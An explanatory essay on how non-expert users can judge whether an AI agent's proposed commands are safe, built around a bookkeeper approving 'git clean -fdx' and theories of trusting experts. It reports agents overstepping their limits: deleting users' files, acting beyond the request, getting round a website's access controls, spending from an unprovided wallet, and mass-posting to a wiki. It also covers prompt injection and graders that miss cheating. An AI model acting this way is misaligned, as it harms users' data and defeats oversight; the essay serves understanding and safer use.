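# How non-experts can judge whether an AI's technical actions are safe

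## What a user is asked to judge when an agent wants to act

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. It can read the amount on a photographed receipt, as a chatbot can, and then file the receipt in a company's expense system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, describes how agents work in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). An agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result and adjusts its plan, and it repeats this loop until it finishes or needs something from the user. In Anthropic's example, an agent submits the receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap. The agent pauses to ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again.

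Many of an agent's actions are commands, which are lines of text that make a computer do something, such as delete files or install a program. Most people operate a computer by clicking, but programmers often type commands in a plain text window called a terminal. Commands suit an AI model because its output is text. One short command can do the work of a thousand clicks, such as deleting a thousand files, and files deleted this way usually skip the recycle bin. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may run hundreds of commands and file operations on someone's own machine with that person's privileges. The agent can therefore reach the same files as its user.

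A permission prompt is a message that lets the user allow or refuse one action by the agent. In Anthropic's apps, users can decide for each kind of action whether the agent may always take it, must ask first, or may never take it. For example, a user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require a prompt before it sends an invitation.

Programmers were the first to see these prompts, and software development is still the main use of agents that run commands, but other people have quickly followed. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates the wider shift to the beginning of 2026, when ordinary users began to let agents manage their calendars and work with their files. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the number of individual non-developers using Codex, the company's command-running agent, grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early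 June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that people with no programming background were using Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, to file taxes and book theatre tickets. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) picture the typical user as an office worker who wants to sort files or send a batch of emails, and who uses AI-written code with no meaningful review.

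These users still make decisions, but rarely about commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by who made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, including which commands to use. At a permission prompt, a person who had left the choice of commands to the agent has to decide whether to allow one.

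Often that person is a novice, someone who cannot judge claims in a field from their own knowledge of it. Someone can be a novice in one field and an expert in another. Anthropic's researchers describe an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce, and notices when the script mishandles a case at month-end.

### The bookkeeper and "git clean -fdx"

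Suppose a bookkeeper relies on a small program that a former colleague wrote, which reads invoices and produces a monthly report. One morning the program stops working. The bookkeeper asks an agent to make the project run again. The agent reads the error messages and proposes a command:

`git clean -fdx`

The bookkeeper can allow it or refuse it.

Git is a version-control program, which keeps a history of a project so that people can return to earlier versions of its files. The history covers only the files that someone has added to it, called tracked files. Everything else in the project's folder is untracked. Most projects also have a list of files for Git to ignore. Some of these are clutter that the computer can regenerate. Others are private, and stay out of the history because anyone who copies the project also copies its history. The bookkeeper's ignore list covers the folder of invoices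 and a file of passwords for the bank and the accounting service.

| Part of the command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `git` | starts the version-control program |
| `clean` | deletes untracked files, from the current folder downwards |
| `-f` | "force": confirms the deletion, which Git's usual settings require |
| `-d` | extends the deletion to untracked folders |
| `-x` | extends it to files on the ignore list |

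The three letters are separate options that can share one hyphen, as in `-fdx`. The x is the harmful one here because it makes Git delete the files on the ignore list, including the passwords and invoices, which it would otherwise keep. Git also deletes every other untracked file in the folder.

The deleted files disappear for good because Git can restore a file only from an earlier copy, and the command removes untracked files, which Git has no copies of. *Stashing and Cleaning*, a chapter of Git's official handbook, warns that "there is often no retrieving" their content. Only a copy somewhere else would help, such as a backup or an old email attachment.

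The proposal makes some sense, because files left over from earlier runs can stop a program from working, and Git's manual mentions clearing them out as a use for the x option. In a folder that held only code, a programmer might approve the command without checking further. A careful programmer would first replace the f with an n to get a dry run, which lists what the command would do without doing it. The bookkeeper could easily read that list and see "invoices" in it.

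Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported similar losses on its forum. In *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands*, a user with little knowledge of Git had asked the agent to synchronize two machines. The agent ran a command that moved untracked files into Git's own storage and removed them from the folder, including credential files the software needed to run. Prejsnar (2026) reported in *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* that an agent's clean-up had deleted files that had never entered Git's history. Cursor support confirmed that "git clean deletes permanently" and suggested looking for copies that Windows or the editor might have kept outside Git. Support attributed the loss to a setting that lets the agent run commands without asking.

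### Three questions behind one click

Allowing a command answers three questions at once, and the bookkeeper is not equally badly placed on all of them.

The user is asked to judge what the command will do. This is a question about software, and even a programmer cannot answer it from the text on the screen alone, since the effect of `git clean -fdx` depends on what is in the folder. Other commands reveal even less. Zhong and colleagues cite `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code setup.py contains, so anyone who approves the command also approves code that the command does not show.

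The bookkeeper has more authority than anyone else to judge whether the command serves the request. The request was for a working report, and a report on invoices is worth little without the invoices. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) base much of their case for keeping people involved on the argument that some safety decisions depend on facts about the user that the request left out, and that a more capable model cannot supply them. But the bookkeeper can use this knowledge only after learning that the command deletes the invoices. Even then, the bookkeeper cannot answer the technical question of whether old leftovers caused the fault.

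A user asked to approve an action needs to know whether it can be undone. Two commands may look the same to the user even though only one is reversible. Both `git clean` and `git stash --all` can clear untracked files from a folder, but Git's handbook recommends the second as safer, and it keeps a copy that another command can restore. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Among those reports that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% involved a total or partial loss that nobody could repair, 29% took substantial effort to put right and 31% were easy to reverse. People seldom report deletions they quickly reversed, so the share of permanent losses among all agents' errors is probably lower. Some effects, such as leaking a password, cannot be undone, but a novice can make deleted files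 recoverable by keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach.

### Where the danger comes from

A dangerous command can appear in a permission prompt for different reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes honest mistakes, overeager behaviour, hidden instructions in what the agent reads, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. The company was not seeing the last of these in practice when it wrote in March 2026.

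In an honest mistake, the agent has the facts wrong. For example, it treats a shared resource as a test copy, or a user's only invoices as leftovers. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde (~). In a command, a bare tilde stands for the user's home folder, so the agent deleted the home folder instead.

An agent exceeds its instructions when it does more than the user asked for, usually while pursuing something the user did ask for. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user wanted to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent started deleting those on a remote server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that in the worst result, agents modified unrelated files in 21.5% of file-management tasks.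 The agents often still appeared to complete their tasks, so a user who checked only the outcome would have missed the overreach.

Someone can also plant instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as though they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of an email in the user's inbox that contains instructions to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, worries about prompt injection more than accidental damage.

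Zhong and colleagues attributed 130 of their 290 reports to actions that did not match the user's intent, 56 to instructions that the model failed to follow and 21 to prompt injection. Some reports fall under more than one heading. Accidents probably dominate the record partly because people notice them. Victims of credential theft are often unaware of it, and the collection contains such cases only because security researchers reported them.

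The wording of a command doesn't show which of these dangers is present. The bookkeeper would see the same prompt whether the agent proposed `git clean -fdx` because it mistook the invoices for clutter, because it noticed them but put the repair first, or because the notes in a downloaded component include an instruction to run that command before every build. If the user asks what is in the folder, an agent that has made a mistake may correct it, but one influenced by planted text may repeat the reasons in that text.

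### What prompts show, and when they appear

Wang and colleagues' May 2026 review covers 21 agent products, using public documentation up to April. The products differ widely in what they show users. Some prompts ask the user to allow an action without showing anything else about it. The review places the default prompts of Manus, a general-purpose agent, and of ChatGPT's Actions feature in this group, and describes their users as "essentially guessing". Other prompts show the raw command, as Claude Code's did by default, which technical users can judge but non-technical users typically cannot. A few also explain the risk, as Google's Gemini CLI does when its agent needs wider access.

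For the bookkeeper these would be, respectively, a bare "Allow this action?", the line `git clean -fdx`, and the same line with a note that it permanently deletes files outside Git's history. Only the note would help a novice judge the command, and even it would leave out that the invoices are among those files. Some products show more, such as a before-and-after comparison or an outline of the agent's whole plan. Wang and colleagues found that these displays mostly accompany file edits and plans, and rarely the single commands that make up most prompts.

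All 21 products in the review involved a person in security decisions, but setting a boundary once, before the task began, counted as involvement. Only 15 asked for approval while the agent worked. Sixteen let people limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write rules for it. Wang and colleagues added that no product relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

Claude Code now differs considerably from that description. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would replace permission prompts with an automated check, in which a separate AI model allows or blocks each action before it runs. Anthropic had offered the check as an option since March, and users who had already chosen a different default kept that default. After a block, the agent looks for another way or asks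 the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval. On October 22 Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps the following week, so the change will reach many users who aren't programmers. Part of its reasoning was that users approve nearly every prompt they see.

With such a check in place, the bookkeeper may never see the prompt. If the check allows `git clean -fdx`, the command deletes the invoices before the bookkeeper has read it. If the check blocks the command, the bookkeeper may find out only after the agent has run out of alternatives, and so has fewer but harder decisions to make. The bookkeeper must also decide, without a prompt, when to rely on the check. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to the live systems a business runs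 on, but a novice may not recognise such a change.

Writers disagree about what a novice can rely on instead of judging a command directly. Some argue that users can judge the source of a command without judging the command, while others reply that choosing a trustworthy source itself takes expertise. Philosophers and AI researchers also dispute whether an AI system deserves to be treated as an expert at all. Some engineers would rather limit what the agent can do than ask users to approve each command. Much depends on four disputed questions of fact: whether users catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them, whether people rely on advice more when it is better, whether a user can learn enough by asking questions, and whether a second opinion adds evidence or repeats the first.

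## The view that users can judge the source without judging the command

People act every day on claims they cannot check. A driver pays for a new carburettor because a mechanic recommends it, and a patient takes a pill because a doctor prescribes it. Neither could explain why the advice is right, yet both may have good reasons to trust whoever gave it. If the same holds for agents, the bookkeeper need only know whether the agent that proposed `git clean -fdx` deserves trust, without understanding the command.

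### Hardwig on believing without evidence

The philosopher John Hardwig described how this kind of trust works in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). The layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for a claim. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, for example that the expert has carried out a long and systematic inquiry, and in Hardwig's view they are not evidence for the claim itself. His example was his own belief in relativity, since he lacked the mathematics even to read the books that support it.

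Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether an objection is sound. A patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and then make a diagnosis. By the same reasoning, reading Git's manual for ten minutes would not entitle the bookkeeper to overrule a good programmer on how to repair the project. But the bookkeeper could overrule the programmer's claim that nobody needed last year's invoices, because the programmer is a layperson on that question.

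Deferring to an expert is only as good as the choice of expert, and Hardwig doubted that laypeople can choose well. He wrote that someone who cannot follow an expert's reasons also cannot determine whether the person is an expert. Good questions expose only the more obvious quacks. Asking a second expert about the first can help, but the layperson then depends on the second expert too. Hardwig thought laypeople could still refuse to defer when they suspect that an expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He thought such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself.

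In a later paper, Hardwig called this trust blind. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues, against Hardwig, that people who believe something on an expert's word can have evidence for it. For the bookkeeper, whether such reasons are available matters more than whether they are called evidence.

### Goldman's reply

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman agreed with Hardwig that a novice usually lacks the expert's own reasons. But he argued that a novice may still have grounds to think those reasons are good, or better than a rival expert's.

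Goldman imagines someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while a stranger describes the passing traffic. The listener can reasonably believe the stranger until the listener looks up and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. Learning that the stranger could not see the traffic is enough to make the belief unreasonable. Some agent products show the steps the agent has already taken, so the bookkeeper may be able to check whether the agent listed the folder's contents before proposing to delete them. If it did not, the bookkeeper can refuse the command without knowing what the x option means.

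Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the expert's field and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement is one that the novice can check. Some esoteric statements are hard even to understand, while others are perfectly clear but still impossible for the novice to verify. An agent's explanation of its command could easily contain all of these:

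| The agent's statement | The bookkeeper's position |
|---|---|
| "The x option includes ignored files." | Esoteric: the bookkeeper may not know what an ignored file is |
| "Leftovers from earlier runs are causing the fault." | Esoteric: the meaning is clear, but the bookkeeper cannot check it |
| "This folder holds nothing you need." | Exoteric: the bookkeeper can open the folder and look |

The statement about the folder is false, and the bookkeeper could find that out in seconds. The error would be a reason to doubt what the agent wrote about Git and the fault. If the statement had been true, it would have supported the rest only weakly, because listing a folder is much easier than diagnosing a program.

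Since esoteric statements make up much of an expert's argument, Goldman looked for evidence elsewhere as well. He named five sources:

- the arguments that the experts present
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", who assess experts, as a university does when it awards a degree
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman considered a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree. The bookkeeper usually has only one agent and no other source of expertise, so there is often nothing to compare the agent with.

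### Arguments with no opponent

A novice can learn from an argument directly or indirectly. In Goldman's terms, direct argumentative justification requires good reason to accept the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. A programmer can often meet this requirement by reading the agent's explanation, but the bookkeeper mostly cannot. Indirect argumentative justification comes from how an expert argues. The novice infers from the performance that one expert knows more than the other, and that this expert's conclusion is therefore more likely to be true.

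Goldman means a performance that shows "dialectical superiority", which he distinguishes from debating skill. Suppose one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence, and the other never answers those rebuttals. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but the pattern suggests that the first expert knows the subject better. Quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because well-coached witnesses give them too.

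A user facing a permission prompt has no such exchange to watch. A second programmer might object that the x option will delete the invoices, but without one, the objection comes up only if the bookkeeper thinks of it. Researchers have tried to provide opposing arguments by having AI models debate each other, but ordinary permission prompts don't involve a debate.

The weaker signs are almost worthless here because a language model can explain a mistaken command as quickly and smoothly as a sound one, at almost no cost to the user. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they do for expert witnesses.

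In *Experts*, a later chapter that shares Goldman's main title, Thomas Grundmann gives skill in debate little weight even in human experts, because a quack may debate as well as a competent expert, or better. Counting only good objections and correct answers would fix the test, but a novice would need expertise to identify them. This criticism is strong against any test that rewards polish, but weaker when one side simply ignores what the other has said.

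The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed a test for that case in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier just repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist. Anderson calls this dialogic irrationality. The bookkeeper could use the same test: if the bookkeeper writes that the folder contains invoices, and the agent repeats that the command only removes clutter, the bookkeeper has good reason to refuse.

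Anderson points out that an answer can pass this test and still be wrong. If the denier had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would have been false but still had the form of a rational response. Language models are good at producing that form. An agent might write that the invoices are safe because Git keeps a history. That would address the bookkeeper's worry, but it would be false because the invoices were never in the history. The test therefore helps users notice when an agent ignores an objection, but not when its answer is plausible and wrong.

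### Agreement, ratings and credentials

A novice who cannot weigh one expert's arguments can ask what other experts think, but Goldman warns against simply counting how many agree. Followers who believe whatever their guru believes add no evidence by agreeing, and neither does the fourth person to repeat a rumour. According to Goldman, another expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert was more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. If the bookkeeper pastes the command into a new chat with the same model, the second answer may repeat the first one's mistake. Git's handbook or the former colleague who wrote the program would be a more independent source.

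Anderson relies more on consensus. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can work out whom to believe about climate change. She recommends checking reviews of the published research, surveys of experts and statements by leading scientific bodies, and she counts only those found in the first few results of a simple search or in prominent links from them. The method suits the general question of what `git clean -fdx` does, since the official handbook documents the command and warns about it.

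The bookkeeper cannot learn what is in the folder this way, because no community of experts has looked there. The bookkeeper probably cannot learn whether this particular agent is safe to use with these particular files either. Where experts have not reached a consensus, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement. The bookkeeper can do something similar by refusing the command for now, though the program will stay broken a little longer.

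Credentials are a more formal kind of endorsement. Anderson ranks sources from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to leaders of the relevant field, and gives much more weight to people who do research in that field. An AI model has no degree or career, so the nearest equivalents are its scores on standard tests, published reviews and approval by an employer's IT department.

A test score shows how often a model completed the test's tasks, but not whether it overreached along the way, as agents did in SWE-MISBEHAVIOR. The bookkeeper may learn more from an IT department's approval, because the department's staff can try the agent on the company's own systems and would have to deal with any damage. Anderson's ranking also helps users choose among people who comment on agents. A researcher who publishes on agent security deserves more weight than a distinguished scientist from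 another field.

Later work suggests that novices may find Anderson's criteria harder to use than she supposed. People who already hold a mistaken opinion need the criteria most but are the least likely to apply them correctly, because they lack relevant knowledge and tend to resist correction. One suggested remedy is for novices to assess themselves as they assess experts. For example, a bookkeeper who has happily used an agent for months could ask, before reading any reviews, what discovery would be a reason to stop using it. Someone who cannot think of one is probably not weighing the evidence.

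### The maker's interests

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it makes sense to believe the other. Goldman adds that interests can also distort an honest opinion. He cites a 1999 study which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He considers interests one of the easier things for a novice to discover. The bookkeeper needs no technical knowledge to see that a company selling an agent wants people to trust it.

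That interest is a reason to discount the company's praise for its own product, but it does not make the praise false. A company whose agents kept deleting customers' invoices would lose customers, so it also has a commercial reason to prevent harms that customers notice. That reason does not extend to harms they would never notice, so the company's assurances about those deserve the least weight.

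Comparing what rival companies say does not remove the problem. Goldman warns that a whole field can share a bias, for example when researchers exaggerate the strength of their findings to attract funding. All makers of agents benefit if the public sees agents as safe, so their agreement that agents are safe adds little evidence.

A company's admissions are more credible when they go against its own interest. For example, Anthropic described an agent that began deleting branches on a remote server after a vague request, and the company had little to gain from inventing the episode. But Anthropic chose which episodes to describe, so a reader can believe each one without assuming there were no others.

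### Track record and the eclipse

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, but it is unclear how a novice could use them. To score an expert's past answers, the novice has to know which were right, and a novice cannot judge that.

His solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In his example, ordinary people today can only guess whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see. If someone repeatedly makes claims that others cannot yet check, and the claims keep turning out to be true, a novice can conclude that this person has special knowledge without knowing what it consists of.

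Repairs work the same way. When an air conditioner breaks down, most people do not know how to fix it, but they can tell afterwards whether it runs. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck, because there are so many possible repairs. Goldman adds that once novices have verified a few experts, they can reasonably place some trust in the people those experts train or recommend. A layperson can therefore check the starting point of Hardwig's chain of experts.

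Grundmann accepts the argument but thinks it has narrow limits. Historians and philosophers make few predictions that anyone can test, and laypeople cannot follow many laboratory tests. But he counts device repair among the favourable cases. When an agent proposes a command to fix a program, it implicitly predicts that the program will work afterwards, and the bookkeeper can see whether it does. Twenty successful repairs are evidence that the agent is good at repairs.

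Visible results are weaker evidence that the agent is safe. The bookkeeper can see that the monthly report works again, but may not see that the repair also changed a security setting or copied a password. A missing invoice may go unnoticed until an auditor asks for it. It would help to ask the agent, before it acts, which folders will disappear and which will remain. The bookkeeper can then check the answer by looking at the folders, without understanding Git.

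Another difficulty is that waiting to see whether a prediction is right can be harmful. People can safely wait to see whether an eclipse forecast comes true, but the bookkeeper would learn that a prediction about `git clean -fdx` was wrong by losing the invoices. It is sensible to test such predictions on a copy of the folder, where a mistake does no lasting damage.

Users can also pool their experience. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte used real people's probability judgements to simulate communities whose members gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed them. The members learned whom to trust even when each relied only on individual experience, and they learned faster when they shared reputations. This method suits agents better than human experts in one respect, because many people can use the same model. But a shared reputation can reflect only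 the failures that somebody notices and reports.

### What 300 safe actions show

Suppose the bookkeeper has allowed 300 of the agent's actions and none did any harm. Let p be the probability that a single action does harm, and assume for now that p is the same for every action and that one harm does not make another more likely. The chance that all 300 actions are harmless is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p were 2%, that chance would be about 0.2%, so the record is strong evidence against a rate that high. If p were 1%, the chance would be about 5%.

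By convention, statisticians often rule out values of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. For n actions, the upper limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is approximately 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After 300 actions without harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence.

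The record is consistent with a harm rate of about 1%, at which the next 300 actions would cause three harms on average. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

| Actions, none harmful | Highest harm rate the record allows, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

(The figures for 6 and 20 actions come from the exact equation, because the shortcut is inaccurate for such short records.)

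A 1% rate of harmful commands is high for an agent that works quickly. If it runs 100 commands a day, one a day will be harmful on average. At 0.01%, it would run one harmful command every 100 days on average, but the bookkeeper would need to see 30,000 harmless commands to establish a limit that low.

Real records are usually weaker evidence than the table suggests, because actions differ in risk. Most of the 300 may have only read files or run the program. If just six deleted anything, the user has only those six from which to judge deletions, and a record that short is consistent with a harm rate of up to 39%. The actions may also be linked. An agent that misunderstands a task can get every step wrong, so 300 actions in ten tasks may be closer to ten independent trials than to 300.

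Updates weaken the inference further. A company can replace the model behind an agent while keeping the same name and interface. The old record is still some evidence if the new model resembles the old one, but a novice cannot tell how similar they are. A cautious user would start counting again, and after 20 harmless actions by the new model the limit would be 14%. The agent's circumstances can change too. After months in which nobody planted instructions in the material the agent reads, a user still knows little about what it would do if someone did.

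Rare disasters are especially hard to judge from personal experience. Suppose an agent destroys something important once in every 1,000 actions. After 300 actions each, about 74% of its users would have seen no such loss, and they could recommend the agent in good faith. The rule of three also counts every harm equally, although losing a draft letter matters far less than losing control of a bank account.

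Some harms never enter the record. If the bookkeeper would notice only one harm in ten, 300 apparently safe actions limit the rate of noticed harms to 1%, but the rate of all harms only to about 10%. Users may notice almost no password leaks, so a long record without a visible leak sets almost no limit on the rate of leaks.

### The companies' published incidents

Companies can see failures that an individual user would miss, and some have begun to publish them. In September 2026 OpenAI released six reports of misbehaviour by its models, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By mid-October its disclosure page covered 19 incidents (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026), most of which had taken place in May or June.

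A novice can follow much of what happened in these cases. In one, a government website blocked an internal OpenAI model's first request, and the model got round the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and used the wallet to make a payment that its task required. The model questioned in its written reasoning whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The bookkeeper, whose project folder contains the passwords for a bank account, can see why this matters without understanding cryptocurrency.

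The reports are much less useful for estimating how often an agent does harm. They list 19 incidents but not the number of actions among which OpenAI found them, so a reader cannot calculate a rate. The cases Forlini describes in detail come from testing and internal research, where a model may have different tools and safeguards from those in a customer's app. The bookkeeper also cannot rank companies by the number of incidents they report, because that would favour a company that published nothing.

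Delay also limits the reports' value. The wallet incident happened on June 26, but OpenAI didn't discover it until September and reported it publicly in October. By then GPT-6 Astra had replaced the GPT-5.6 Sol family as the company's flagship model. OpenAI also said it had since strengthened its security, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. The published record therefore describes earlier models and safeguards, and a novice cannot tell how much of it still applies.

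Companies can overlook harms for the same reason that users do. In the hospital case, another AI model that graded the work did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argued that when a scoring program does not detect a model's cheating, it rewards the model and makes cheating more likely. A bookkeeper who judges the agent only by whether the report works scores it in a similar way.

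The page may also be incomplete, because OpenAI decides what goes on it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers and traced them to OpenAI's agents. A day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Anderson looks for people who answer criticism, so by her standards the quick response counts in OpenAI's favour, while the earlier silence counts against it. Tyler Johnston, founder of an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events, and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

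Records kept by outsiders can fill some of the gaps. The OECD incident monitor entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers reports that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, and notes that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. The entry's text is AI-generated and draws on a press article, so it is better evidence that users reported losses than of what caused them. But it describes the kind of loss the bookkeeper faces, and anyone can understand it without knowing any commands.

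## The view that choosing a trustworthy expert itself takes expertise

A bookkeeper who consults incident reports, reviews and a company's own statements still has to decide which of them to believe. Goldman offered his five sources of evidence to help with such decisions. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that these sources help much less than Goldman hoped, because a novice needs expertise to apply them when experts disagree.

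### Levy's argument

Levy accepts that Goldman's five sources contain real signs of reliability, and that people already use them. He objects that in persistent disputes, such as those over climate change or the covid lockdowns, both sides can usually point to good credentials, confident arguments and supporters. The novice then needs knowledge of the field to work out which side's signs are genuine.

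Under Goldman's test of dialectical superiority, a listener judges experts by whose objections go unanswered. Levy thinks the test exposes people who barely know the subject or argue badly, but it does not separate an honest expert from a well-briefed industry spokesman, because both have replies ready. He expects a prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. The listener would have to understand the subject to tell a sound rebuttal from one that only seems sound.

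Agreement among experts looks more promising. Levy grants that a novice can easily discover that climate scientists agree, and that their agreement is evidence. But Goldman's warning about followers applies here, and people who reject a consensus often say its supporters have merely followed one another. To answer that charge, a novice would have to know how much the experts rely on each other and whether that is too much.

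Scientists rely on each other heavily, and usually for good reason. Co-authors often cannot repeat each other's work, and a biologist may accept evolutionary theory without being a specialist in it. How much scientists should rely on each other differs between fields, and Levy thinks only someone who knows a field well can judge the right amount. A bookkeeper who reads ten favourable reviews of an AI agent has a similar problem. The bookkeeper can easily spot copied wording, but will find it much harder to tell whether reviewers who ran their own trials all used the same flawed test.

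Levy also doubts that good results show as much as they seem to. New brake pads that work well are evidence that a mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Likewise, if the monthly report works after the agent runs `git clean -fdx`, the bookkeeper learns that the program runs again, but not whether the agent had to delete anything.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert tries to settle a question in someone else's field. For example, a specialist in the evolution of viruses trespasses by judging whether the benefits of lockdowns outweigh their costs, and that judgment is unreliable despite the specialist's training. Levy argues that a novice who picks the winner of a dispute between experts does much the same with less training, and so has a reason to distrust their own choice.

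### How trust spreads

In Levy's account, people use signs of reliability to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a person with a degree, and someone who trusts a newspaper will trust the experts it quotes. Levy compares viewers of Fox News with readers of the New York Times. Few people in either group check an expert's record, and both groups respond sensibly to cues such as a job title. If one group ends up with worse beliefs, the cause is usually the sources it trusted to begin with.

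Suppose the bookkeeper trusts an agent because the employer's IT department approved it, while a colleague trusts a different agent because a favourite video presenter recommended it. Both have placed their trust reasonably, and telling them to check credentials would not show who chose better. Levy advises people to "trust well", but admits that this advice may not be very useful.

Levy would rather change the conditions in which people decide whom to trust. As societies grew larger and trade more anonymous, buyers could no longer depend on knowing the seller, so governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed ways to vouch for goods and for people's credit. He wants something similar for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He acknowledges that the governments or companies running such a system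 would be tempted to abuse it.

### Huang's simulation of track records

Levy is doubtful about track records because they are hard to interpret. In *Track Records*, Alice Huang removed that difficulty by simulating a community of scientists who could all see one another's full, correctly scored records. The community still often failed to recognise its most accurate members.

The simulated scientists try to work out how often a coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, with a random error that is larger for some than for others. They also consult the colleagues with the best records. The most selective consult only the top 5% of the community, and the least selective consult the top half. Each scientist then combines the two kinds of information:

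new belief = c × (belief from own evidence) + (1 − c) × (average belief of those consulted)

The weight c lies between 0 and 1 and varies from one scientist to another. Someone with c = 1 ignores everyone else.

A scientist's record is the average score of their predictions about the next toss. Each prediction scores 1 − (q − x)², where q is the predicted probability of heads and x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A prediction of 30% heads scores 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 0.91 if tails.

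For comparison, Huang ran a version in which the scientists ranked each other by record but took no advice. Averaged over 600 runs, their beliefs were less accurate when they took advice. Taking advice also made recognition a much poorer guide to accuracy, so an outsider who believed the most consulted scientists would have done worse than in a community without advice.

In Huang's explanation, a good record after only a few tosses may be mostly luck, but others already consult the scientists who have one, so those scientists' errors spread. Longer records would be more informative, but by the time they exist, the scientists' beliefs have converged and their records barely differ. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who predicts 70% loses 0.2100 points per toss on average, and someone who predicts 72% loses 0.2104. It would take a very large number of tosses to distinguish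 a difference that small from chance.

Two changes to the simulation supported this explanation. When the scientists waited for 50 tosses before taking advice, their accuracy improved greatly. When half of them chose whom to consult at random, which reduced the influence of the early leaders, accuracy improved a little. Huang doubts that real communities can easily do either. Waiting is often impractical, and each scientist has good reason to consult the people with the best records, even if the community benefits when some scientists consult others.

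Other simulations had more encouraging results. In Douven and Kriegeskorte's simulation, sharing reputations helped people learn whom to trust. Huang also discusses a model by Bruner and Holman in which reliable networks emerge. Huang attributes the difference partly to the model's slower learning, which leaves more time for exploration. So the danger seems to come from acting on records too early, not from using them.

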